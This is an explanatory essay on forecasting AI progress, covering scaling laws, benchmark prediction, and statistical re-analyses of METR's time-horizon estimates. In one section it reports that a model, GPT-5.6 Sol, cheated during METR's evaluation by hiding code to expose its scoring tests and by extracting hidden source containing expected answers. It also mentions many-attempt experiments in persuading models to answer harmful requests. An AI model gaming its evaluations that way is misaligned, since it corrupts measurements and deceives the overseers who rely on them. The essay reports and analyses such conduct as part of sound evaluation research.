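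Percentage errors in predicted loss need a reference point, because much of the loss is irreducible and easy to predict. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) reports that a law fitted to models of 14 and 30 million parameters transferred "cleanly" to models of 60 to 600 million. The typical error on the larger models was 0.079 in the logarithm of the loss, or about 8%, compared with 0.048 on the runs used in the fit. On a loss of 2, an 8% error would be 0.16, as much as Chinchilla's entire loss above the refitted irreducible value. Researchers could use a law that inaccurate to see the general direction of improvement, but not to choose between two good designs.

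In the successful forecasts, the researchers kept the training recipe consistent and carefully tuned the small runs. Those successes don't guarantee that a forecast will hold for a new architecture or different training data, since either can change the curve.

### From loss to success on tasks

Users care whether a model can answer questions or write working code. Researchers often predict this in two stages, from compute to loss and then from loss to the score on a benchmark, a standard set of test questions. In the simplest case the score is

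y = a·e^(cx) + b

where x is the loss on a fixed sample of text and a, b and c are constants estimated for each task. Plotted against e^(cx), the scores then lie on a straight line.

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier experiment and found that only 18 (39%) followed such a line closely. On the other 28, scores fell as the loss improved, changed direction, scattered too much, showed no trend, or stayed low and then jumped. A jump can't be predicted from small models' scores, because they stay near the level of random guessing until it happens.

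The sample of text used to measure the loss also matters. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two collections of web text, C4 and RedPajama. On a conversational question-answering test, the RedPajama models appeared to improve sooner when the loss was measured on C4. The order reversed when the loss was measured on computer code, even though the models and their test scores were the same.

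A trend found by one team may also fail to appear in another team's models. A second experiment included ten of the same tasks, and three of them scaled differently there. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, changed direction in the first experiment but followed a clean trend in the second, where the questions had a different number of answer choices. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the second experiment showed no trend because its models covered too narrow a range of losses.

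The BoolQ case suggests that some of the 28 irregular tasks would look regular with a wider range of models, and so that the 39% figure depends on the models tested. Lourie and colleagues limited their conclusion to current practice and allowed that better methods might make more tasks predictable. The team that ran the original experiment had mainly forecast the average error over many tasks, and had warned that single tasks were harder to predict. Lourie and colleagues' result is still a good reason to check each task before relying on a forecast for it.

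Researchers at Apple got better results by skipping the loss. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, related accuracy Q directly to training compute with

−ln Q = A/C^α

after rescaling multiple-choice scores so that random guessing counts as zero. If α is 0.15 and a model scores 40%, ten times as much compute raises the score to 52% and a hundred times as much raises it to 63%. The curve can start slowly, steepen and then level off towards 100%, as many benchmark scores do.

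Krajewski and colleagues ran 130 training experiments with models of up to 17 billion parameters. To test their formula for predicting benchmark scores from training compute, they fitted it to runs of at most 6×10^21 FLOP and predicted the scores of runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The average error over twelve benchmarks was 2.0 percentage points, ranging from 0.5 on SciQ (science questions) to 5.6 on GSM8K (school mathematics problems). A more flexible curve with a bend in it had an average error of 2.5 points. They argue that two-stage methods do worse because the errors of the two stages add up.

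These results are compatible with the 39%. The Apple researchers kept the ratio of tokens to parameters at 20 for this test and used one training recipe, which removed many of the differences that had disrupted trends elsewhere. They fitted the curve only to runs that scored at least 5 points above random guessing. Excluding lower scores is sensible because they are mostly noise, but it means the method cannot predict when a model will begin to succeed at a task that all the smaller models fail. The researchers also extrapolated by a factor of only 6.7, compared with Marin's 300.

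OpenAI had attempted a longer extrapolation for GPT-4 in 2023. Krajewski and colleagues recount that OpenAI predicted the model's average performance on a set of programming problems from models trained with up to 1,000 times less compute. OpenAI noted that larger models could do worse on individual problems even while the average improved smoothly. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) takes a more modest approach and estimates the score a developer can expect to reach with high probability for a given amount of compute, whatever the details of the recipe.

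### How averaging produces a power law

An average can follow a power law even when none of its components does. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) explains exactly why this happened in one case. In earlier experiments, seven models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters had made up to 10,000 attempts at each of 128 mathematics problems. A problem counted as solved if any attempt succeeded. The negative logarithm of the average success rate fell roughly as a power law in the number of attempts.

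This is puzzling, because the attempts are independent. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, the probability that all k attempts fail is

(1 − p)^k

which falls exponentially. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues confirmed that the success rates on single problems behaved this way.

The power law comes from the spread in difficulty across problems. In an example with 15 problems, eight have a success probability of 0.1 per attempt, four of 0.01, two of 0.001 and one of 0.0001. The middle columns of the table give the probability that a problem is still unsolved.

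| Attempts | p = 0.1 | p = 0.01 | p = 0.001 | p = 0.0001 | Average success | −ln(average success) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 99% | 99.9% | 99.99% | 5.6% | 2.88 |
| 10 | 35% | 90% | 99% | 99.9% | 37.4% | 0.98 |
| 100 | 0.003% | 37% | 90% | 99% | 71.6% | 0.33 |
| 1,000 | 0% | 0.004% | 37% | 90% | 89.1% | 0.12 |
| 10,000 | 0% | 0% | 0.005% | 37% | 97.5% | 0.025 |

From 1 to 1,000 attempts, each tenfold increase divides the value in the last column by about 2.9, which gives an almost perfectly straight line with a slope of −0.47 on logarithmic axes. Failures in each group of problems fall quickly once the number of attempts is large enough, and by then most of the remaining failures come from a smaller group of harder problems.

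The line stops being straight when there are no harder problems left. The next tenfold increase in attempts divides the last column by 4.7. Extended to 100,000 attempts, the straight line would predict a failure rate of 1.4%, but the true rate is 0.0003%. Without the hardest problem, the line would break after about 100 attempts instead of 1,000.

For a smooth spread of difficulty, let f(p) be the density of problems with success probability p. When k is large, (1 − p)^k is close to e^(−kp) for the small values of p that still matter. If f(p) is close to c·p^(b−1) near zero, with c and b positive constants, the average failure rate is about

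∫ e^(−kp)·c·p^(b−1) dp = c·Γ(b)·k^(−b)

where Γ(b), the gamma function, does not depend on k. The exponent b is therefore set by how many very hard problems the test contains. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues also proved the converse under mild conditions, that a lasting power law in the average requires this concentration of problems near zero. They found a case without it in experiments on persuading models to answer harmful requests. One model gave way on every request within the permitted number of attempts, and its average failure rate fell faster than any power law.

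The model gains less from each new attempt because of the mixture of problems. The attempts themselves are identical, although the straight line alone could suggest that the model tries its best ideas first. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues needed the results for each problem to find this out, because the average doesn't show them. Those results also give better forecasts. On artificial data with a known exponent, estimating the exponent from the spread of single-attempt success rates gave about a tenth of the relative error of fitting a line to the averages.

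They suggest that such spreads may be common because benchmark designers deliberately include problems of varied difficulty, and because researchers are more likely to notice and publish a power law than an irregular curve.

They also conjecture that scaling laws for training have a similar origin, in which the loss is a sum of many parts that shrink at different rates. The slowest-shrinking part would dominate at large compute, which would justify leaving the smallest models out of a fit. Nobody has shown that training loss works this way. If it does, the fast-shrinking parts still contribute in small runs, so a power law fitted to those runs will tend to be too steep and its forecasts for large models too optimistic.

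## How METR estimates a time horizon, and what re-analysis changes

METR estimates time horizons in two stages. It first fits a curve relating each model's chance of success on a task to the time the task takes humans. The model's horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. METR then fits a straight line to the logarithms of these horizons against the models' release dates. Statisticians inside and outside METR have mainly re-examined the first stage, where the choice of curve, the choice of tasks and errors in the human times can each change a leading model's horizon by about a third.

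### From task results to a horizon

The task set METR introduced in January 2026 has 228 tasks, up from 170 in the original paper. Most (157) come from HCAST, a collection of software tasks that take people between a minute and 30 hours. Another 66 are single steps that take between 1 and 30 seconds, and five are machine-learning research problems from RE-Bench, each rated at eight hours. Examples from Kwa and colleagues include picking out the shell script from four file names (3 seconds), repairing the input files of a molecular simulation (9 minutes) and making a program that tests trading strategies run 30 times faster (8 hours).

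METR connects a model to software tools and has it attempt each task about six to eight times. A program scores every attempt. Some tasks have a graded score, and for those METR sets the pass mark at the level that human professionals reached, so every attempt ends up as a success or a failure. The success curve is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where p is the probability that the model completes a task with human time t. The constant h is the 50% horizon, because p is one half when t equals h. The constant β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The odds of success, p/(1 − p), are (h/t)^β, so doubling a task's length divides the odds by 2^β.

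For the 80% horizon, p is 0.8 and (t/h)^β must be 1/4, which gives

t = h·(1/4)^(1/β).

Alexander Barry, a statistician who works with METR, published figures for Claude Opus 4.6 in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) that imply a 50% horizon (h) of about 12 hours and a slope (β) of about 0.6. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), which is about 71 minutes with these values. The same curve gives the model a 91% chance of success on a 15-minute task and a 40% chance on a 24-hour one. With the same h and a β of 1, the 80% horizon would be 3 hours.

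METR estimates h and β for each model separately by maximum likelihood. The tasks fall into about 80 families of similar tasks, and METR divides each task's weight by the square root of its family's size. A family of 16 tasks therefore counts as much as four unrelated tasks.

The fitted curve has only two constants, too few to fit its top and bottom separately. In *Clarifying limitations of time horizon* (2026), Thomas Kwa of METR points out that a model can improve on the tasks it completes 20% of the time and get a shorter 80% horizon as a result, because its fitted curve becomes shallower. He suggests using a spline, a flexible curve made of smoothly joined pieces.

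A 50% horizon also does not mean that the model has an even chance on every task of that length. METR's web page of estimates, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon at the time was 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks between 90 minutes and 3 hours long, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

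The slope of the straight line in the second stage is less sensitive to the choice of tasks than any single horizon is. If METR picks tasks that are unusually easy for their length, every model's horizon comes out too long. Kwa and colleagues are therefore more confident in the slope than in any particular model's horizon.

### Where the human times come from

METR pays professionals with an average of about five years' experience to do the tasks under much the same conditions as the models. A task's human time is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so if one person took an hour and another took four, the human time is two hours. In the original study, people made 558 attempts at the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks and succeeded in 286. The other 272 attempts are not used to calculate the human times.

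*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), a re-analysis by two statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, reports that METR had no valid measurement for 29% of its current tasks and used an expert's estimate instead. The share rises to 84% among tasks of eight hours or more, which matter most for the newest models. Only five tasks take 16 hours or more, as The Decoder reported, and none takes longer than 30 hours.

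METR timed people who were new to the code they worked on, which lengthens the human times. On some real issues from METR's own software projects, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained those projects. METR advises readers to think of a two-hour task as two hours of work for a new hire or a freelancer.

### A penalty that made the curves too shallow

On 3 March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in the first stage that had lengthened the 50% horizons of recent models by up to a quarter. Its program had been maximizing the likelihood minus a penalty proportional to β². Analysts often add such a penalty (regularization) to avoid extreme estimates when data are scarce. Here it pulled β towards zero, which made every success curve too shallow.

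A shallow curve lengthens a strong model's horizon because most of the tasks are shorter than that horizon. Suppose a model succeeds on 80% of 75-minute tasks. Its 50% horizon is 9.1 hours if β is 0.7, and 12.6 hours if the curve is shallower, with a β of 0.6. For a weak model, most tasks are longer than its horizon, so the same penalty tends to shorten it. According to Barry, the correction cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and changed those of earlier models less.

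Failures on very easy tasks also make the curve shallow. Maximum likelihood penalizes a curve by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to each observed result. With h at 12 hours and β at 1, the probability of failing a one-minute task is 1 in 721, so a single failure adds 6.6 to the penalty, compared with 0.7 for a failure on a 12-hour task. The fitting program can reduce the 6.6 to 4.0 by lowering β to 0.6, but this also extends the far end of the curve towards longer task lengths, where there are few tasks to constrain it.

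To demonstrate the effect, Barry replaced all of Claude Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes with successes and refitted the curve. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered record was strictly better than the real one. The 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours. The same change did not substantially affect any other model's 50% horizon, because no other model was as close to the edge of the task set.

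### Other curves and other tasks

Barry tried about a dozen alternatives. In one, he capped the probability of success at 99.5%, because people also fail trivial tasks once in every 100 or 200 attempts. In another, he gave all models the same β. He also fitted curves with thicker tails, minimized squared errors instead of maximizing the likelihood, and drew curves that follow the local success rate without any formula. Across reasonable methods, Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon varied by a factor of about 1.5 and its 80% horizon by a factor of 2. Most of the alternatives shortened the 50% horizon and lengthened the 80% one.

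He compared the curves by cross-validation, leaving out one family of tasks at a time. The curve with a shared β predicted the held-out results best, apparently because estimating a separate slope for each model adds more noise than information. Several other curves, including METR's own, did about equally well, so this test rules out few of the curves.

One of the alternatives assumes that an attempt fails at the first fatal mistake. If the chance of such a mistake is a constant c per unit of time, the probability of success on a task of length t is e^(−ct), and the 80% horizon is always ln 0.8/ln 0.5, or 32%, of the 50% horizon. Holmes and Schmitt (2026), in *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler*, found moderate support for this formula on 50 computational mathematics problems. The Weibull curve in Barry's comparison generalizes this model by letting the chance of a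 mistake change during the task. It puts Claude Opus 4.6's 80% horizon at about 10% of its 50% horizon, not 32%, so a constant rate of mistakes describes the results on METR's tasks poorly.

The choice of tasks can matter as much as the curve. METR has published 34 of the 228 tasks, and without them Claude Opus 4.6's horizon drops by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. For most other models the difference is 5 to 10%. Claude Opus 4.6's drop comes almost entirely from RE-Bench, where it did far better than its predecessor, with the success rate on one problem rising from 0% to 100%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on any of the public tasks, and the model does well on similar optimization problems elsewhere. Barry therefore took the result as a sign of how much a handful of tasks can change a horizon.

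Replacing the old task set with the new one had effects of similar size. In the figures METR published with the new set, before the March correction, GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, while a November 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. Barry considers task selection the largest source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in each direction. METR's published intervals include this uncertainty because METR calculates them by resampling tasks and task families.

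### Errors in the human times

The published intervals don't account for error in the human times. To measure that error, Barry compared different people's times on the same task and compared experts' estimates with times measured later. He concluded that 80% of single attempts are within about a factor of 3 of a task's true human time and that 80% of estimates are within a factor of 4.

Such errors make the longest recorded times too high on average, just as luck inflates the top scores in an exam. A model that completes a 10-hour task recorded as 20 hours gets credit for a 20-hour task. Random errors also weaken the measured relation between task length and success, which flattens the curve and shortens the 80% horizon.

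Barry estimated the size of the bias with a method called SIMEX, short for simulation and extrapolation. Since nobody can remove the noise from the data, the analyst adds more of it and watches what happens. Barry multiplied the human times by random factors, created 200 noisy datasets at each of several noise levels, and refitted the success curve to each. He then fitted

H(λ) = H₀·e^(kλ)

where H₀ is the original horizon and λ is the amount of added noise, with λ = 1 meaning as much again as the data already contain. Setting λ to −1 gives an estimate without noise. For Claude Opus 4.6 the fitted curve rises by 57% between λ = 0 and λ = 1, so the corrected horizon is 12 hours divided by 1.57, or 7.6 hours.

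The table gives the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 under four of the curves. The first column of figures is calculated from the percentage changes Barry reports.

| Success curve | Uncorrected | Corrected for noise | Corrected, private tasks only |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's curve | 12.0 hours | 7.6 hours | 5.3 hours |
| Success capped at 99.5% | 11.2 hours | 7.1 hours | 5.2 hours |
| Same β for all models | 8.4 hours | 7.9 hours | 5.6 hours |
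| Weibull | 11.2 hours | 6.8 hours | 5.2 hours |

The four curves nearly agree after the correction, which suggests that noise in the human times caused much of their disagreement. The correction is very uncertain because it extrapolates from noisier data to data cleaner than any that exist. In the simulations, doubling the noise sometimes left the horizon unchanged and sometimes more than doubled it. Barry roughly estimates a 30% reduction in the best models' horizons, but he could not rule out anything from zero to 60%. As a simpler check, he capped the human times at eight hours, which shortened recent models' horizons by only 10 to 15%.

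Accounting for failed human attempts has the opposite effect and makes horizons longer. People who gave up on a task would have needed longer than those who finished it, so averaging only the successes underestimates the human time. Barry did not correct for this. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, found that including the failures lengthens horizons by 28 to 47%. A bias of that size could offset Barry's noise correction, so it is unclear whether the true horizons are longer or shorter than the published ones. The post also reports that uncertainty in the human times widens the intervals around horizons by 14%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The trend could still be biased if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, but checking this would require METR to release more data.

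### A horizon that depends on the treatment of cheating

In June 2026 METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that it cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same standard tools. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test or using a forbidden method. In one task GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to expose the tests that would score it, and in another it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

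METR normally scores cheating as failure, which gave a horizon of 11.3 hours with a 95% interval of 5 to 40 hours. When it discarded the cheating attempts, the estimate rose to 71 hours and the interval ran from 13 to 11,400 hours, because several of the most informative long tasks had no results left. Counting the attempts as successes gave more than 270 hours, nine times the length of the longest task in the set. The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, a much larger gap than any Barry found between success curves.

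METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It used other benchmarks and the long-term trend to judge that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. That may be a sensible way to assess the risk from one model, but a horizon interpreted using the trend cannot also be evidence for the trend.

By then METR had already warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In November it released an update in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update adds tasks that would take people far longer, along with more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Longer tasks help constrain the far end of the success curve, but timing people on them is harder, so errors in estimated human times are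 likely to matter more.

### Item-response theory

METR assumes that two tasks with the same human time are equally hard for a model. Item-response theory, which test designers have used since the 1960s, does without this assumption. It estimates the ability of each student and the difficulty of each question together, from the pattern of right and wrong answers. In a common version, the probability p of a right answer satisfies

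ln(p/(1 − p)) = a·(θ − b)

where θ is the student's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is the question's discrimination, meaning how sharply it separates strong students from weak ones. If a is 1 and the student's ability is one unit above the difficulty, p is 73%.

METR's success curve has the same form, with ln h as the ability and ln t as the difficulty. The main difference is that METR fixes each difficulty in advance from the human time, whereas item-response theory would infer it from the models' results. Giving each task its own difficulty makes sense because models tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks. Kwa and colleagues found an average correlation of about 0.73 between models.

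Jonas Moss applied the theory to METR's data in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (2026), a LessWrong post mainly about the shape of the growth curve. He assumed that a task's difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time humans take, plus a random amount for each task. His Bayesian analysis started with a range of plausible values for each unknown and used the data to narrow it. He found that tasks of similar length varied widely in difficulty, and a sizable share were as hard as ordinary tasks more than 20 times as long.

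### Typical tasks and random tasks

Because of this variation, an 80% horizon can mean two things. It can be the task length at which a model has an 80% chance of completing a typical task, one of average difficulty for its length, or the length at which it completes 80% of tasks picked at random. Moss calls the second the marginal horizon and argues that it is the one that matters in practice.

To illustrate how far apart they can be, suppose a model's success curve for typical tasks has an h of 100 minutes and a β of 1. A third of tasks are typical, a third are as easy as typical tasks a tenth as long, and a third are as hard as typical tasks ten times as long.

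| Human time | Easy tasks | Typical tasks | Hard tasks | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 99% | 91% | 50% | 80% |
| 25 minutes | 98% | 80% | 29% | 69% |
| 100 minutes | 91% | 50% | 9% | 50% |

The 80% horizon is 25 minutes for typical tasks and 10 minutes for random ones. The success rate on typical 25-minute tasks is already 80%, so easy tasks can raise it by at most 20 points, while hard ones lower it by 51. At the 50% horizon these gains and losses cancel, so the horizon is 100 minutes for both typical and random tasks.

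Moss found a much wider gap in METR's data. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR had published an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes. Moss calculated 21 minutes for typical tasks and 0.8 minutes for random ones. He concluded that METR's figures described typical tasks and overstated what models could do at 80% reliability by roughly a factor of ten. He expected the correction to delay forecasts by no more than about a year, since it shifts every model's horizon by a similar factor. But if growth stays exponential, his own table gives a 20-month delay, with models reaching an 80% horizon of one month in February 2029 for typical tasks and in October 2030 for random ones.

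Kwa and Barry replied in the comments that METR's method comes closer to the random-task definition, because METR fits its curve to the results of all tasks, easy and hard, and never calculates what a task of average difficulty would be. The invented example supports them. A single success curve fitted to the averages in the last column has an h of 100 minutes and a β of 0.6, and it crosses 80% at 10 minutes, which is the correct answer for random tasks. The variation in difficulty has already made this curve shallower, so a separate correction for it would count it twice. Moss conceded that he had been wrong to say METR measured typical tasks, but doubted that its figures matched either definition.

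Barry agreed with Moss that the random-task horizon is the right one to report. He had built a Bayesian version of METR's analysis, which gave 80% horizons for recent leading models about twice as long as METR's. He suspected that his analysis and Moss's treated estimated human times differently. Moss included tasks with estimated times when he measured how much difficulty varies, so an expert's bad guess about a task's length made the task look unusually hard or easy. Barry calculated his horizons only from tasks that people had completed. Moss accepted that this could explain the gap, and had warned in the post that treating human times as exact made his intervals too narrow.

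Barry's later note allows a more direct check of the factor of ten. One of his alternative curves follows the local success rate without assuming a formula or a distribution of difficulty. His figures imply that this curve crosses 80% at about 67 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6, close to the roughly 70 minutes from METR's curve. If METR's 80% horizons were ten times too long, the success rate would fall below 80% at around 7 minutes. This is evidence against Moss's claim for tasks as METR has timed them, and correcting for errors in the human times would probably lengthen the 80% horizon.

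### One shared curve for all models

Nguyen and Fithian, the Berkeley statisticians, also used item-response theory, but they estimated from the data how difficulty depends on human time. They analysed METR's results for 26 models, up to Claude Mythos Preview, which METR had added in May 2026. Their baseline was the version with the same β for every model, which had done best in Barry's cross-validation.

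Their first alternative is

ln(p/(1 − p)) = α − β·f(log₂ t)

where α is a model's ability and f is a spline that can bend but never falls. In the baseline, f is a straight line. Barry had tried splines too, but he fitted a separate one to each model, and they did not beat the simpler curves. Nguyen and Fithian used a single spline for all the models, so the results of all 26 contribute to its shape.

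Their second alternative models each task's difficulty as the sum of the spline's value, an amount shared by the task's family, and an amount specific to the task. The family amount replaces METR's square-root weighting. It can directly represent that a model that does well on one task in a family will probably do well on the others.

The second alternative also drops the assumption that repeated attempts at a task are independent. Under that assumption, the baseline predicts that an AI model's attempts at a task would all succeed or all fail about 60% of the time, but they actually do so 83% of the time. Six independent attempts with an even chance of success would all have the same result only 3% of the time, yet GPT-5's did on about two thirds of the tasks near its horizon. A sixth attempt at a task therefore adds much less information than a first attempt at a new one. METR's intervals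 already allow for much of this dependence by resampling whole tasks and task families, but its fitted curves do not.

The spline is close to a straight line over most of the range but almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes. In that range, tasks that take humans longer are hardly any harder for a model, so horizons there are difficult to estimate. Suppose a model's success rate falls only from 55% on 2-minute tasks to 45% on 30-minute tasks, crossing 50% at about 8 minutes. An error of five percentage points in the success rate would move the horizon to 2 minutes or to 30.

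The new fits most change the estimates for six models from around the time of GPT-4, which have METR horizons of between 2 and 15 minutes. Some of the new estimates fall outside METR's 95% intervals. For the strongest models, the baseline and both alternatives give nearly the same horizons, so the re-analysis mainly revises the older part of METR's chart. The new fits do not answer Barry's question about noise, because Nguyen and Fithian take the human times as given.

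The comparison of the fits used five-fold cross-validation, with each task family kept within a single fold, and four scores. Two of the scores measure how close the predicted probabilities are to the results. The other two test the horizons by penalizing each failure on a task shorter than the model's horizon and each success on a longer one. For the 80% horizon, the penalty for such a failure is four times as large as the penalty for such a success. Each score was calculated under three weightings of the task families, which made twelve comparisons.

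Both alternatives scored better than the baseline in all twelve comparisons, and the baseline beat METR's original curve in eleven. The comparisons reuse the same tasks and attempts, so they are weaker evidence than twelve separate tests would be. For most individual models, the differences are too small to distinguish from chance. The improvement appears in the pooled results, and much of it comes from the models with horizons in the flat stretch.

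Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential rise. None of their fits uses release dates, so the rise in the estimated horizons does not come from an assumption in the first stage.

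## Whether a doubled horizon means doubled capability

METR's horizons have risen exponentially under every success curve statisticians have fitted to its data. Many readers conclude that AI capability is growing exponentially too, which assumes that a model with twice the horizon is in some sense twice as capable.

An ordinal scale only ranks things, like finishing places in a race. On an interval scale, such as degrees Celsius, equal steps also represent equal differences in the thing measured. Saying that something has doubled also requires a true zero, which Celsius lacks. Claims about the speed of progress need at least an interval scale, because "progress is accelerating" compares the size of this year's gain with last year's.

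According to the interval-scale objection, no existing scale measures AI capability in equal steps from a true zero. A student who answers 60% of exam questions is probably better at mathematics than one who answers 40%, but not one and a half times as good. Researchers can measure loss precisely, but nobody knows how much more capable a model becomes when its loss falls by 0.1. Horizons are measured in minutes, which have a true zero and equal steps, but they describe the length of tasks, and equal steps in length may not be equal steps in ability.

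### How the Epoch Capabilities Index is built

The Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI publishes, combines many benchmarks into one number per model. Single benchmarks are of little use for long trends because models reach the top scores within a few years. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method, which they applied to 179 models and 38 benchmarks. They had 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible pairs, and assumed that

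score = σ(α_b·(C_m − D_b)), with σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

where C_m is the capability of model m, D_b the difficulty of benchmark b and α_b its steepness. This is close to item-response theory, with each benchmark treated as a single question. A program adjusts all the values together until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones. Overlaps between benchmarks let it compare models that never took the same test.

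The predictions stay the same if every capability and difficulty is raised by the same number, or if they are all doubled and every steepness α is halved. The researchers therefore have to choose a zero and a unit. The paper gives the common-sense test WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and a steepness of 1, which puts GPT-4 at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI evaluations, explains that the published index instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

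Those choices are as harmless as choosing between Celsius and Fahrenheit. The choice of σ, the link function, is a problem because it determines how large a step in capability each gain in score represents. Suppose three successive models score 50%, 88% and 99% on a benchmark. The table gives the sizes of the two steps under three link functions common in statistics.

| Link function | From 50% to 88% | From 88% to 99% | Second step divided by first |
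|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, as in the index | 1.99 | 2.60 | 1.31 |
| Normal (bell curve) | 1.17 | 1.15 | 0.98 |
| Complementary log-log | 1.12 | 0.78 | 0.69 |

The units differ between rows, so only the last column can be compared across them. The same three scores show progress speeding up, holding steady or slowing down, depending on the link function.

Having many benchmarks reduces this freedom, because one value of C has to fit all of a model's scores. But it does so only if every benchmark has a curve of the same shape, apart from its position and steepness. If each benchmark can have its own curve F_b, an analyst can replace C with any increasing function g(C) and redraw the curves to match, since

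F_b(C) = F_b(g^(−1)(g(C))).

The predicted scores stay the same whichever scale is used, so no benchmark result could show which scale is right. IQ has a similar weakness because traditional tests convert people's ranks into positions on a bell curve, which makes the step from 85 to 100 equal to the step from 115 to 130 by definition.

The ranking of models is much more reliable than the size of the gaps between them. A single number per model predicted scores fairly well, with an average R² of 0.81 on benchmarks with more than 40 scores. Exceptions included Claude models, which did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear what a capability score of 3 means. They also point out that splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight, even though the underlying results would be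 the same.

### One record on two charts

On the index, the leading models improved by about 0.55 a year, in roughly a straight line, while METR's chart for the same period curves steeply upwards unless its axis is logarithmic. The two charts contain much of the same information. Ho and colleagues found that the logarithm of a model's horizon is close to a linear function of its index value, with an R² of 0.85:

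horizon in minutes = e^(3.69·C − 4.58).

The table applies this formula to four models.

| Model | Index value | Gain | Horizon from the formula | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.60 | | 4 minutes | |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 1.97 | 0.37 | 15 minutes | 11 minutes |
| o1 | 2.28 | 0.31 | 46 minutes | 31 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 0.37 | 181 minutes | 135 minutes |

The first and last gains are equal on the index, but in minutes the last is 12 times as large.

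METR's own scores show the same pattern. Its tasks range from one second to 30 hours, a span of 16.7 doublings. Suppose that their lengths are evenly spaced on a logarithmic axis, and that a model completes every task shorter than its horizon h and no others. The share s of tasks it completes is then log₂(h)/16.7, with h in seconds, so

h = 2^(16.7·s).

Each doubling of the horizon adds 6 percentage points to the score. A comment under *How to game the METR plot*, a 2025 post by the LessWrong user shash42, gives scores of 66% for o3, 70% for GPT-5 and 75% for Claude Opus 4.5. It puts Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at about twice GPT-5's and three times o3's, while the 6-point formula gives 1.8 and 2.8 times. A steady gain of 10.5 points a year would double the horizon about every 207 days, which is METR's long-run rate.

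Treating the horizon as capability itself leads to odd conclusions. After METR's March 2026 correction, the horizon is 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6. If capability were proportional to the horizon, the 426 minutes gained between these two models would exceed all earlier progress. On a logarithmic axis, the same gain is 1.3 doublings, a tenth of the 13 doublings between GPT-2's two-second horizon and that of Claude Opus 4.5.

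The arithmetic is correct, but this example relies on a very uncertain horizon. Without METR's public tasks, Claude Opus 4.6's horizon is 431 minutes. If removing those tasks lowers Claude Opus 4.5's horizon by 5 to 10%, as is typical of other models, the update from 4.5 to 4.6 adds about 160 minutes, or 60% of all earlier gains combined. The objection doesn't depend on this pair of models, because in any exponential trend that starts near zero, the latest doubling adds about as much as all the earlier ones together.

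One reason to prefer the logarithmic axis is that the time people need for a task may grow exponentially with its difficulty. A problem slightly beyond someone's skill can take them many times longer than one they know how to solve. A related reason, given by a member of the METR team in a reply under *How to game the METR plot*, is that a complex task often consists of several simpler ones, so each extra level of complexity multiplies the time. If so, horizons can grow exponentially while ability improves steadily.

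A measure of usefulness might settle which axis to prefer, but the horizon is not such a measure. In METR's January 2026 statement of limits, Thomas Kwa wrote that doubling the horizon does not double the degree of automation. A model that needs help half as often will probably fail in more complicated ways, so each intervention takes longer. In a reply, the METR team member guessed that on tasks much longer than the horizon, a doubling might speed up work by a factor of only about 1.2.

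If every doubling had that effect, the speed-up would still grow exponentially, because raising an exponential to a fixed power only changes its doubling time. The speed-up would double after 3.8 doublings of the horizon, or about every 2.2 years at METR's long-run rate. Taking the logarithm of an exponential would instead give a straight line. The interval-scale objection shows only that a chart of horizons cannot rule out such linear growth in AI's usefulness.

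### Whether the method guarantees an exponential

In *How to game the METR plot*, shash42 argued that METR's method produces the exponential trend almost automatically. METR fits a logistic success curve, so solving one more task multiplies a strong model's horizon instead of adding a fixed number of minutes. shash42 calculated horizons from each model's overall accuracy and the distribution of task lengths, with β fixed at 0.7, and still got an exponential trend without using data on which tasks each model had solved.

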